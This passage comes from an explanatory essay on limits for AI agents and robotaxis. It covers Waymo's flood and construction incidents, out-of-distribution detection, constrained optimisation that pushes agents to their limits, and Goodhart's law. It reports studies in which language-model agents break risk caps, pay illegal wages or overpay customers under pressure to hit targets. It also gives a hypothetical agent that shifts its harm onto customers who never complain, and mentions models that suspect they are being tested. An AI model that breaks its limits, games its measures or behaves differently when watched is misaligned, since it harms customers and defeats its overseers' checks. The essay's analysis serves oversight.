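The narrower scope depended on knowing in advance where floods were likely. On 20 May, a violent storm and clogged drains flooded streets in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports the company's explanation that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's other internal triggers took effect. The signal that should have activated the restriction arrived after the flood.

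One passenger's car got stuck three times in that storm, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported (AJC, 2026). Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while traffic in the next lane was getting through. Waymo told the newspaper that official alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer a question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main. A burst main can flood a road on a dry day, when a limit based on weather would not take effect.

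By autumn, Waymo was suspending service earlier. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that the company suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November. Five days later, it acted on a forecast and stopped service before a storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Acting on a forecast removes the delay that caught the Atlanta car, but it can also leave customers without rides on days when the roads turn out to be passable.

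### Were these envelope failures at all?

An engineer could fairly object that this has little to do with envelopes. Waymo's stated causes are a perception error (the car did not recognise the construction zone) and a priority error (it ranked the hazards wrongly). Roadworks have always been part of driving. If a human driver steers between cones into a work site, we call it bad driving, not a departure from an operational design domain. On this view, the cars had a bug that should be fixed, and talk of conditions and limits adds nothing.

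The objection is partly right. Nothing in the recall reports suggests that freeway construction looked different in April from how it had looked when Waymo tested its cars, so the case is weak evidence of a distribution shift in the strict statistical sense. The state of particular roads changed from one night to the next. A competent driver is supposed to cope with that, so the cars plainly needed better software too.

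But an envelope defined by conditions can't be separated from perception. A rule against entering closed lanes depends on the component that decides whether a lane is closed. When that component misreads the cones, the car leaves its permitted conditions and has no record of having done so. The objection fits the San Antonio flood even less well, because there the car did detect the danger but lacked an adequate rule for what to do at the edge, which is one of the four parts of an envelope.

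Waymo's own conduct in the spring points the same way, though not strongly. After the San Antonio flood and the freeway incidents of May, it first withdrew a permission and left the software fix for later. In November it updated the software first and stopped freeway rides only after California's order. A company might also withdraw a permission over any fault that it couldn't fix overnight, so none of this establishes what kind of fault it was. The distinction still has practical consequences. If the problem is only a bug, the company can restore the permission once it has installed the fix, and in June Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after the first cars received theirs. If the problem is also that the car can't tell when it has left its permitted conditions, someone should test that ability separately before restoring anything. The California regulator now asks for roughly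 this. Potter reports that it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them. (How much proof should be enough is a question about revising envelopes.)

### How a system can notice an unfamiliar case

Some conditions, like the country on an order, are easy to check directly. For the rest, a system needs a general way to tell that a case is unlike those it was tested on. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. In most methods, the developer collects familiar cases and chooses a score that measures how unusual a new case is. The score might be the model's lack of confidence, the disagreement among several separately trained models, or the distance between the new case and the familiar ones in the model's internal representation. The developer then computes the score for familiar cases held back from training and sets a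 threshold that, say, only 1% of them exceed. In use, the system treats any case above the threshold as possibly outside the operating envelope.

A useful score for the refund agent would be based on combinations. One previous order is normal for a customer, and so are six previous claims, but a customer with both is very odd.

The developer can choose a detector's false-alarm rate in advance because it depends only on familiar cases, which are available, but the detection rate depends on unfamiliar cases that the developer doesn't have. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of exits" always refers to a set of exits that someone assembled for a test.

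There is also a mathematical ceiling. Let P be the distribution of familiar cases and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones. For any detector that looks at one case at a time,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the new fraudulent claims resemble ordinary ones so closely that the distance is 0.1. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can then catch at most 11% of them, however clever its design. For the headphones the distance is zero. The claims look the same before and after the rule changes, so a detector that reads only claims can't do better than raising alarms at random.

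Even when the two distributions are far apart, somebody has to find a score that separates them without having seen Q. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that in several general settings no learning method can guarantee finding such a score from familiar data alone, though it is possible under narrower conditions. In practice, reasonable-looking scores can fail badly. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to the animal and vehicle photographs.

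A high score also means only that a case is unusual. A claim written in verse would set off many detectors even though it might be genuine, while the $90 refund on top of a replacement would probably set off none.

### A hundred exits in a million decisions

Suppose a shop has a detector far better than you would expect given these limits. It catches 95% of real exits and raises a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary cases. The agent makes a million decisions, of which 100 are real exits.

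| | Real exits | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or less than 1%, are true. The detector works properly, but ordinary cases outnumber exits by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on ordinary cases produces far more false alarms than true ones.

At 10,000 actions a day, the refund agent would take 100 days to reach a million actions. Staff would see about 101 alarms a day, of which roughly one would be real. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than eight hours, a full-time job for one person. If that person dismissed every alarm unread, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and they might well start dismissing them after a few weeks.

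For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, from 1% to about 0.0095%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more exits. A second check on every flagged case is usually better. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag about 90 real exits and 100 false alarms. Independence is hard to achieve, though, since a strange but harmless claim may well trigger both checks.

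Exits are much easier to detect when they come in clusters. On a normal day the agent produces about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. If all 100 exits happened on one day, because of a faulty product feed for example, the day's alarm count would jump to about 194. Anyone watching the daily total would notice at once, though they couldn't tell which alarms were real. A shop can therefore use the detector to spot a sudden change in its business even if the detector is nearly useless for judging single refunds.

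It also helps if the response to an alarm causes little disruption. Waymo's June software slowed the car when it detected that it *might* be in a construction zone. A false alarm then delays the passenger only a little, so the company can use a sensitive detector. The San Antonio car shows the risk in this approach, because slowing down for possible flood water also causes little disruption but is the wrong response if the water is too deep.

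### What past behaviour can rule out

If a shop can't reliably detect new conditions, it might try to predict what its agent would do in them from a record of, say, a million refund decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this kind of prediction in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent has an internal model of how the world works and chooses the actions that are best according to that model. An observer sees the agent's behaviour in known settings, but not the model, and tries to predict its choices in new ones.

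They prove that if the observer knows nothing about how the new setting differs, past behaviour does not rule out any decision. For any action the agent might take, some internal model fits everything the observer has seen and would lead the agent to favour that action in the new setting. More observations of the old settings don't help.

An agent that has always refused claims without a photograph may treat photographs as evidence that the goods are damaged, or it may have learned that auditors mark down refunds without them. Both agents behave identically while the auditors are there, so the shop can't tell from its old records which one it has. In a new market with no audits, the first keeps refusing these claims and the second starts paying them.

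The theorem concerns what an observer can rule out, not what is likely. Most agents that behave sensibly in one market will probably behave fairly sensibly in a similar one. The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour, and an observer who could inspect the agent's internal workings might do better. Even so, it undermines the common argument that an agent should get wider permissions because it has worked without incident for a long time. A clean record supports trust in conditions like those it covers, but to extend that trust to other conditions, the shop needs an assumption about what has changed.

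Such assumptions are often available, and the same paper shows that they restore some predictability. If the observer knows something about the shift, such as which feature of the environment will change, they can use the agent's past behaviour to rule out some of the decisions it might make.

A simpler calculation shows how partial knowledge helps. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds 1% of familiar cases, and the shop knows that 10% of cases in a new market will be unfamiliar. If the shop assumes nothing about how the agent treats those, the overall rate of wrong refunds is between 0.9% and 10.9%, which is a wide range but much narrower than 0% to 100%. To be certain of staying under its limit of 2%, the shop must keep the agent's unfamiliar cases to about 1% of the total and send the other unfamiliar cases to staff.

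Waymo knew after April that its cars might meet closed ramps, and after May it knew about lanes marked off with cones. It can reproduce both on a test track, and Paoletto notes that it already uses closed-course trials to prepare for a new city. Closed lanes were therefore not a wholly unknown shift, and the theorem does little to excuse the incursions of October and November.

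## Why an agent that optimises ends up at its limits

When a limit stops an optimising agent from doing something that would raise its score, the agent gains by getting as close to the limit as it can. Even a small change in conditions can then push it over the limit, whereas the same change would do little harm to an agent operating well inside. This incentive to approach the limit can be proved for a simple model of an agent, and safety researchers have described a looser version in human organisations since the 1990s.

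### Reward, cost and a limit

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t* the agent is in some situation, or state, s_t and chooses an action a_t. The action earns a reward r(s_t, a_t) and incurs a cost c(s_t, a_t). The next state depends on the current state and the action, usually with some chance involved. "Cost" means whatever the limit counts, such as wrong refunds, and needn't be money. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its total reward and cost are

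J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ]

where E is the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The agent's problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. If the best permitted policy has a cost of exactly d, the limit is an active constraint.

### Why the best permitted policy spends the whole budget

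Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which every best permitted policy is exactly at the limit, d. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be free to use any stationary policy (one whose probabilities don't change over time). At least one policy must satisfy the limit, and every policy that would be best without the limit must break it.

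The proof is by contradiction. Let π* be a best permitted policy, and suppose it stays strictly below the limit, so that J_c(π*) < d. Let π_r be a policy that would be best without the limit. By assumption, π_r exceeds the limit, so J_c(π_r) > d. It must also have a strictly higher reward than π*, because otherwise π* would be a best policy without the limit that also satisfies the limit, which the last condition rules out.

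Now mix the two, giving π_r a weight of λ and π* a weight of 1 − λ. The reward and cost of the mixture are weighted averages:

J_r(mix) = (1 − λ) · J_r(π*) + λ · J_r(π_r)

J_c(mix) = (1 − λ) · J_c(π*) + λ · J_c(π_r)

Any λ above zero gives the mixture a higher reward than π*. The mixture also stays within the limit as long as

λ ≤ (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*))

The right-hand side is positive because we assumed that π* left some budget unspent. Some permitted policy would then earn more than π*, which is impossible because π* is the best permitted policy. So π* must spend the whole budget.

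The mixing step needs justification. Fan and colleagues describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares belongs to some stationary policy, so the mixture is a policy the agent could follow.

### The refund agent at its limit

Suppose the refund agent can handle a case carefully or fast. Careful handling scores 10 and produces no wrong refunds. Fast handling scores 20, because customers get an answer at once, but it produces 50 wrong refunds per 1,000 cases. The shop's limit is 20 wrong refunds per 1,000 cases. If the agent handles a share *p* of its cases fast, it scores 10 + 10*p* and produces 50*p* wrong refunds per 1,000 cases. The limit therefore allows *p* to be at most 0.4. Since the score rises with *p*, the best permitted policy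 is *p* = 0.4, which scores 14.

| Cases handled fast | Score | Wrong refunds per 1,000 | If fast handling becomes 10% more error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 13 | 15 | 16.5 |
| 40% | 14 | 20 | 22 |
| 100% | 20 | 50 | 55 |

If fast handling becomes 10% more error-prone, perhaps because of a new product line, an agent at 40% breaks the limit. An agent at 30% would have given up one point of score and could have absorbed a rise of a third. (Some training methods keep a margin like this deliberately.)

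Improvements don't create a margin by themselves. Suppose the developers halve the error rate of fast handling to 25 per 1,000. The best permitted policy then handles 80% of cases fast, which puts the whole improvement into its score, now 18, and still produces 20 wrong refunds per 1,000.

*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small change in conditions can push optimised plans over a limit. The researchers' software plans trips on a budget. Because prices are uncertain, it may release a plan only if the chance of overspending is at most 10%. Every plan it released met that limit when the researchers simulated prices again, but only 0.7% did when prices were spread 25% wider than the software had assumed. The other plans each had a more than 10% chance of overspending, though any given trip could still come in under budget. A cruder method, which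 reserved a fixed 30% of each budget for attractions, kept 60% of its plans within the limit under the wider spread, but only because it had left money unspent.

### When a limit does not bind

The main exception is a limit that permits the policy the agent would choose anyway. If fast handling produced only 15 wrong refunds per 1,000, the agent would use it for every case and score 20, with wrong refunds staying at 15 per 1,000. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a real example. An agent had spending caps of $3 to $10 per task, depending on the benchmark, but its most expensive run cost $2.66, so the caps had no effect on it.

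A small change in how tight a limit is can determine whether it binds. In Dev and colleagues' tests, at least one limit was at risk in 88% of requests when the budget was 1.1 times the smallest workable budget. At 1.5 times, the share fell to 20%, and the limit at risk was the traveller's baggage allowance.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can mix different ways of handling cases. If the refund agent had to treat all its cases the same way, the limit would allow only careful handling, and the agent would make no wrong refunds, which is far from the limit. Fan and colleagues note that the result holds for neural networks only when the network can represent a policy as good as the best permitted one.

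With several limits, the same argument shows that the best permitted policy uses up at least one of them, but it doesn't show which one. It is also of little use for limits on single actions. The $100 cap removes larger refunds from the agent's choices. Whether refunds cluster just under $100 depends on whether bigger refunds raise the agent's score, which they might if the agent is trying to avoid complaints.

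### What training produces

The theorem describes the best permitted policy, but a trained agent may not find it. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method from 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update to keep the agent within its limit. The Safety Gym baselines of 2019 included simpler methods that penalise the quantity being limited. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), these did about as well as Constrained Policy Optimization or better.

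A price-based method maximises J_r − λ · J_c, where λ is now the price. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers λ while the cost is below. Belouadah and colleagues explain that the price lags behind the agent's behaviour, so the agent swings back and forth across the limit during training. In the refund example, each extra wrong refund comes with a gain of 10/50 = 0.2 points of score. At any price below 0.2 the agent does best by handling everything fast, and at any price above 0.2 by handling everything carefully. The agent therefore switches between these two extremes as the price drifts around 0.2.

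Fan and colleagues designed a method that pushes the agent towards the limit from either side. They tested it on only one navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and show the results only as curves. The agent trained with their method earned the highest reward and stayed near the limit, while agents trained with the two comparison methods settled well inside it and earned less. This suggests that some agents stay clear of their limits because their training is imperfect, in which case better training would remove the gap.

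Other methods instead exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports that three widely used algorithms had average costs of 47 to 52 on the same task, with a limit of 25. Constrained Policy Optimization kept its average cost to 19, but its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the other three. In practice, trained agents end up on both sides of the limit.

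### An average limit permits bad days

The limit in a constrained Markov decision process applies to an average, so a good day can offset a bad one. The refund agent could handle 40% of cases fast by deciding case by case, or by handling everything fast on two days out of five and everything carefully on the other three. Both approaches score 14 and average 20 wrong refunds per 1,000, so an agent that considers only those two numbers has no reason to prefer either, even though the second produces 50 wrong refunds per 1,000 on its fast days.

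Tetteh and Fleming give a similar example, in which a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is under the limit of 25, even though the cost in one run in ten is four times the limit. They therefore also measure the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, which is 100 here.

That figure ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks. Most of these agents' average costs also exceeded the limit, so their results don't show that limiting the average was the problem. The agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization is a clearer case, because its average cost of 19 was within the limit while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

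Researchers have defined stricter limits. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires every run to satisfy the limit on expected cost. It uses the term "cancel safety" for rules that let slack in one run make up for a violation in another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to each step, so a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one.

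An average limit can also be made to control the chance of any bad event, if it counts the right thing. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a run with T + 1 steps. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the total must average no more than zero. If N is the number of unsafe steps, the total comes to N − δ when later steps count as much as earlier ones. The limit therefore requires E[N] ≤ δ. Since the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them,

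Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ δ

The shop could use this by counting bad days instead of wrong refunds. If it defines a bad day as one with more than 20 wrong refunds per 1,000 cases, and allows an average of 0.05 bad days a month, the chance of at least one bad day in a given month is at most 5%.

Stricter limits reduce performance. At 1,000 cases a day, an agent with a true rate of 20 per 1,000 would exceed 20 on about 44% of days by chance alone. To exceed 20 on no more than 5% of days, it would need a true rate of about 14, which lowers its score to 12.8. Sometimes the loss is much larger. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods on a navigation task full of hazards, and the agents stopped achieving much before their worst runs came within the limit. On some simulated walking and running tasks, by contrast, several methods kept even the worst runs within the limit without losing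 much return.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Limits on measured outcomes can also fail because the measurements are noisy. Suppose the shop audits 1,000 cases for each of several versions of its agent and launches the highest-scoring version with a measured rate of 20 or less. A version that handles 48% of cases fast scores 14.8, but its true rate is 24. It has about a 24% chance of passing the audit by luck. With ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%, and the shop will choose it over a version that keeps to the limit and scores 14. The error here comes only from noise, whereas Goodhart's law describes how pressure on a measure can make it less informative.

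The first version of Dev and colleagues' planner had this fault. It estimated each plan's chance of overspending from 2,000 simulated price scenarios and chose the best plan that passed. When the researchers simulated the chosen plans again with 100,000 new scenarios, 22% failed. The failures were concentrated near the limit. Among plans whose estimated cost was within 0.5% of the budget, 81% failed, and among those more than 2% below it, none did. Choosing from more candidates made failure more likely, as you would expect if plans were chosen partly because of lucky estimates.

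Tightening the limit didn't help much. When the permitted chance of overspending was halved from 10% to 5%, the share of plans that failed the tighter limit rose slightly, to 25%, because the planner picked plans just inside the new limit. A second check on new scenarios, which hadn't been used to choose the plans, did work. After it, no released plan failed and no request lost its plan. This check was also slightly stricter than the 10% limit, since a plan could overspend in at most 8.85% of the new scenarios. But it could not correct for a wrong model of prices, because the plans that failed when prices spread 25% wider had all passed it.

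### Do language-model agents press against stated limits?

The direct evidence is thin. The best test is again from Dev and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the same planning job, the 10% rule and a tool that estimated the chance of overspending. In 54% of the models' plans, the true chance of overspending was between 9% and 11%. Depending on the model and setup, 15% to 30% of plans broke the limit, nearly all of them by less than one percentage point. Rechecking each plan with a program barely helped, because the program used the same 2,000 scenarios as the models' tool.

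The test's tight budgets encouraged the agents' apparent tendency to work right up to a limit. Many of the budgets were close to the smallest workable one, which leaves even a cautious planner little room. With the rechecking program in place, 25% to 43% of requests at the smallest workable budget got a plan that broke a limit, compared with 3% to 12% when the budget was 50% larger.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested how eight models behave when a limit stands between an agent and its target. Most of these models are now well behind the leading ones. When a user explicitly asked a portfolio-managing agent to exceed a cap on risky holdings, none of the models did. When the agent had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%.

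In a longer test, the target rose every ten rounds. All eight models kept to the cap until no permitted trade could reach the target. Over the next ten rounds, seven of them broke the cap in at least 90% of decisions. No model broke it in control runs with a fixed target. A similar test set a wage target below the legal minimum. Five models eventually paid the illegal wage and three never did. An agent that solved the constrained problem would have stopped at the limit and missed its target. Most of these agents treated the limit as something to weigh against the target, so their behaviour was closer to disobedience than to boundary optimality.

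The test closest to the refund agent's case comes from Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*. Several customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limits, and the company also capped the total per customer. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each payment was within the paying agent's limit. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked the customer's payment history less often. Some of them probably exceeded the cap because they hadn't checked the history, which is a different fault from knowingly paying up to the cap.

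Not every agent uses up its budget and stops. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, told an open coding model that it had 1,532 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each task, but didn't enforce the limit. It used 9,281 on average, compared with 10,088 when nobody mentioned a budget. Most of those tokens came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000. The model apparently wasn't using the stated budget to guide how much it used. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, likewise found that leading models keep using up their budget on tasks they are unlikely to complete.

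*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) found both overspending and underspending. On tasks with a cheap solution, all three models tested spent more when the budget was larger, so a higher limit led to more waste. On tasks that needed expensive research, GPT-5.4 rarely paid for it even when the budget allowed. Agents like these can break a limit or fall far short of it for reasons unrelated to optimisation, so the theorem is a better guide to how they will behave after stronger training than to how they behave now.

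### Cost and workload in human organisations

People drift towards limits too, without solving any optimisation problem. The best-known account, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), describes an organisation's work as moving about in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, people won't accept the workload beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

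Managers push for lower costs to move the organisation away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways of doing the job to move themselves away from overwork. Both pressures push the work towards the boundary of safe performance. People try small variations every day and keep those that save money or effort, so the work drifts towards that boundary even if nobody intends it. Written rules don't reliably prevent this, because in practice nobody follows them to the letter.

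The refund agent's limit is a known number, but the people in Rasmussen's account often can't see where the safety boundary is. They see savings at once, while a thinner safety margin may have no visible effect for years. Several layers of protection can make this worse. If one team skips a check and nothing happens because another team catches the error, the first team concludes that the check was unnecessary, and the second team may be concluding the same about its own checks.

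Rasmussen's model helps explain many accidents, but accidents are a biased sample. Investigators study organisations that crossed the boundary and rarely those that drifted towards it and then stopped, so we can't use the model to estimate how common or how fast the migration is.

The shop that runs the refund agent faces these pressures too. If wrong refunds hold steady at 20 per 1,000 for several months, a manager who needs savings may halve the number of audits. The random error in the measured rate then grows by about 40%, while the agent is still exactly at its limit.

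## When the monitored measure changes its meaning

An audit can establish whether a refund decision was right, but audits cost money, so the shop relies on its complaint rate from day to day. Complaints are a proxy measure, a quantity that people monitor because the outcome they care about is hard to observe. The shop cares about harm to customers, such as refusing a refund to someone who was owed one. The 1% ceiling on complaints limits that harm only to the extent that complaints track it, and the link between them can weaken while the complaint rate stays the same. Measure drift is a change over time in how a proxy measure relates to the outcome it stands for.

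### The same 0.8%, five times the harm

Let M be the proxy measure and Y the harm. At launch the shop chooses a threshold for M because, under the joint distribution P₀(M, Y) that holds at the time, a low M nearly always goes with a low Y. The measure has drifted by time *t* if

P_t(Y | M) ≠ P₀(Y | M)

The worst case is a drift that leaves the distribution of M itself unchanged. A monitor that receives only M then behaves exactly as it did at launch. As with the opened headphones, no analysis of M can do better than raising alarms at random. (Unlike in a concept shift, though, the right answers may all stay the same while the figure that the shop uses to check them loses its meaning.)

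Suppose that only harmed customers complain, and that a share *c* of them do. The share of customers harmed, Y, is then the complaint rate, M, divided by *c*. If half of harmed customers complain at launch, a complaint rate of 0.8% means that the agent harms 1.6% of customers. If only one in ten complains a year later, the same complaint rate means that the agent harms 8% of customers.

| | At launch | A year later |
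|---|---|---|
| Share of harmed customers who complain | 50% | 10% |
| Complaints per 1,000 cases | 8 | 8 |
| Harmed customers per 1,000 cases | 16 | 80 |
| Harmed customers that the 1% ceiling allows, per 1,000 | 20 | 100 |

Harm is unlikely to rise fivefold just as complaining falls fivefold unless somebody is using the complaint rate to decide how to run the agent. Suppose that at first only *c* falls. Complaints drop from 0.8% to 0.16%, and the shop takes this as good news. It lets the agent handle harder cases with less checking until complaints are back at 0.8%, which it believes is safe. By then the agent is harming 8% of customers. A steady complaint rate is therefore least reassuring when people, or the agent, have been making adjustments to keep it steady.

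A rise in *c* causes false alarms. If the shop adds a prominent complaint button and *c* rises to 80%, the original 16 harmed customers produce about 13 complaints, and the agent exceeds its limit even though it harms no more customers than before. A manager who is judged on complaints then has a reason to remove the button.

### New customers and new records

The share *c* can fall even if no customer behaves differently. Suppose 50% of harmed regular customers complain, but only 5% of harmed first-time buyers do. If all harmed customers are regulars at first, and the shop then expands until eight in nine are first-time buyers, the overall share falls from 50% to 10%.

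*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the meaning of a proxy can differ between groups. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their health records. The score predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, but it did not measure need equally well. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

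This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a gap the researchers attributed to unequal access to care and unequal treatment within it. They then simulated a corrected list by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the system put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

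That gap is between groups rather than over time, but it becomes drift if a hospital's mix of patients changes, because the same average score then reflects a different amount of illness. Monitoring the accuracy of the cost forecasts wouldn't reveal this, since they could stay accurate throughout.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* retrospectively tested how a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed on later patients. Researchers trained the model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and flagged anyone with an estimated risk above 10%. Per 100 admissions in 2017–2019, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis than it had in the earlier period, and it raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Patients, treatments and record-keeping can all change in that time, and the comparison doesn't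 separate their effects.

Hospitals faced a faster change in 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, from three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients triggering an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April after nurses reported too many.

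That share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so healthier patients were missing. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the daily count would have stayed at 953, which is 14% of the smaller total. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect a change in the patients who were there. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these alerts may have been correct. Even then, they note, many hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and those responses might not suit a patient with COVID-19. This is the best-documented deployed case, and it shows that the practical meaning of an alert had become uncertain, not that the model had become less accurate. The change was also easy to notice because the number of alerts jumped.

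A change in record-keeping can alter a measure. If the shop moves complaints from email to a chat window, and the chat software files half of them as general enquiries, the recorded *c* halves that day. When a language model does the scoring, updating that model can alter the measure too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this evaluator drift and recommends keeping old versions of both the system and the evaluator. Operators can then isolate the change in the evaluator by scoring one saved version of the system with the old and new evaluators, and the change in the system by scoring its successive versions with one fixed evaluator.

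Suppose the shop uses a language model to audit its refunds, and wrong refunds appear to fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 the month the supplier updates that model. If the new version also finds only 12 per 1,000 when it audits the previous month's refunds, the drop is not evidence that the refund agent has improved.

### Goodhart's law

An agent under pressure to keep complaints low can itself break the link between complaints and harm. Suppose half the shop's customers always complain when harmed and the other half never do. At launch the agent's mistakes fall evenly on both groups, so 16 harmed customers per 1,000 produce 8 complaints. The agent then learns to recognise likely complainers from the tone of their messages, and handles them carefully and everyone else quickly. It can now harm 80 customers per 1,000, of whom 72 never complain, and still cause only 8 complaints. Training that rewards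 speed and penalises complaints could be enough to produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

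| Variant | How the link fails | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best scores also chooses lucky errors | The shop launches whichever version happened to get few complaints in its trial |
| Extremal | The link held for ordinary values but not for extreme ones | Moderate complaint rates track harm, but a rate of zero means the form is broken |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for | The shop makes complaining harder |
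| Adversarial | Another party with its own goal works on the measure | The agent shifts its mistakes to customers who never complain |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of models trained to score answers, gives an example of the causal variant. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long. A scoring model that learns to favour length will select longer answers that are no better.

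How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. In the simplest model, the proxy is the true goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If G and ξ are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a version of the agent with a score of M has an expected true value of M/2. On average, half the score is error, but a higher score still predicts a better result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this relationship can reverse if very large errors are common enough. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M, so choosing a version with an even higher score tends to give a worse result. An ordinary sample of cases may contain none of these extreme errors, so a team that has only tested whether M and G agree on average can't rule out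 a reversal.

Customers also respond to the agent. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from using it. The model's true error, which they call its performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

where ℓ is the loss on a case Z. The model appears twice, because it both judges the cases and helps to produce them. In a simulation they ran, loan applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, without becoming any likelier to repay. A detail that once indicated reliability stopped doing so.

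Retraining on the new applications settles if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the applications shift when the model changes, γ measures how strongly curved the loss is, and β measures how quickly its gradient can change. The simulation fitted this pattern. It started from real credit records but used modelled reactions from applicants, so it isn't evidence of how real borrowers behave.

A model that has settled can still be harmful. If a bank charges someone a high interest rate because it expects a default, the rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm the forecast. Nobody has gamed the measure in this case. For this reason, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating the theory as a restatement of Goodhart's law.

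Safety tests of AI models can lose their meaning too, because a good result is weaker evidence of safety when the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release model often suspected this.

### Agents that grade their own progress

A software agent that runs for days often decides, alone or with a second model's help, whether its last change was an improvement. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested how reliable these decisions are by keeping the agent and its tools the same and varying only the kind of information the evaluator received. The strongest evaluator inside the loop read the agent's full output, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the real result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

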